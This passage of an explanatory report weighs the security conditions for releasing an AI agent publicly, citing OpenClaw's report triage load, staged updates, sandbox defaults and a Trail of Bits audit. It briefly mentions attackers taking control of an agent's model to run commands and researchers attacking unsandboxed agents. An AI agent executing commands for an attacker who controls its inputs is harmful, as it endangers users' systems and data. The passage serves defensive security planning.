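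The team also needs time for triage. Suppose reading a report takes 45 minutes, 41% of reports are valid, as at OpenClaw, and each valid one takes another four hours to fix and announce. The average report then takes about 2.4 hours. If the programmers can spare ten hours a week, they can handle about four reports a week, or three if they leave some slack to prevent a long queue. OpenClaw's 83 reports a week would take about 200 hours, or five people working full-time. The reading time and the share of valid reports come from real projects, but the four hours are a guess that the team should replace with a figure from its own records.

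Automatic updates protect users who would otherwise forget to install fixes, and the Cyber Resilience Act will require them by default in many commercial products. But an attacker who takes over the project can use the same system to deliver malware. In February 2026, after attackers had compromised several packages on npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) advised people to turn off automatic downloads from npm and review updates first.

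One compromise is to send each update to a few users before the rest. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a fuller process that Ponduru recommends, in which developers test a new version on recorded tasks and in a sandbox, try it on a small group, and have it independently reviewed before releasing it more widely. They also decide in advance what would make them go back to the old version.

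The update model used earlier shows the downside of waiting. In this example, installations take six hours on average to update, and the team sends the update to 5% of them 12 hours before the rest.

| | Everyone at once | 5% first, the rest after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Installations reached by a malicious update in 12 hours | 86% | 4% |
| Installations without a genuine fix after 24 hours | 2% | 13% |

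The delay seems worthwhile for routine updates, but the team should probably update everyone at once to fix a severe flaw that attackers can exploit easily. The delay helps only if somebody notices a malicious update within 12 hours, and the xz back door went unnoticed for weeks.

Safe defaults have a stronger justification. If an agent runs every command without asking, an attacker who controls the model doesn't need a flaw in the permission check. The team should turn on a sandbox and give the agent access only to the files and accounts it needs, which is one of Trail of Bits' recommendations after the Comet audit. The team must judge how often the agent should ask for approval, since users who see too many requests may stop reading them.

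OpenClaw's defaults show how tempting it is to put convenience first. In May, they allowed every command. The new sandbox for untrusted code in version 2.0, released in August, was off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), an automated summary of a report in *The Register*. Yet Steinberger criticises researchers who attacked OpenClaw agents with broad shell access and no sandbox, and then presented the results as typical.

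The last condition is an audit by outside specialists before launch. Audits find flaws even in software that many people have already searched. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) summarises a Trail of Bits audit that found 24 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, two of them highly severe, after the project had already published more than 600 advisories. In some cases OpenClaw checked one action and then performed another, a problem that researchers had been reporting since February.

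An audit soon goes out of date, though. One maintainer quoted by Trail of Bits had had an audit the year before, and the company's engineers still found nine new vulnerabilities in four days. Agents change quickly, so the team should save some of its budget for another audit after the first major redesign.

Publishing the code could help pay for that. OpenClaw's audit was part of Patch the Planet, which OpenAI runs with Trail of Bits. In its first week, the programme produced 64 proposed code changes for 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). But the programme focuses on critical software, so a small new agent may not get a place.

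If the team can't afford an audit, it could still publish the agent with narrow permissions and a clear warning. If it has no time to triage reports or no working way to deliver fixes, it should stay with its invited users, because publishing would bring in reports it couldn't act on.
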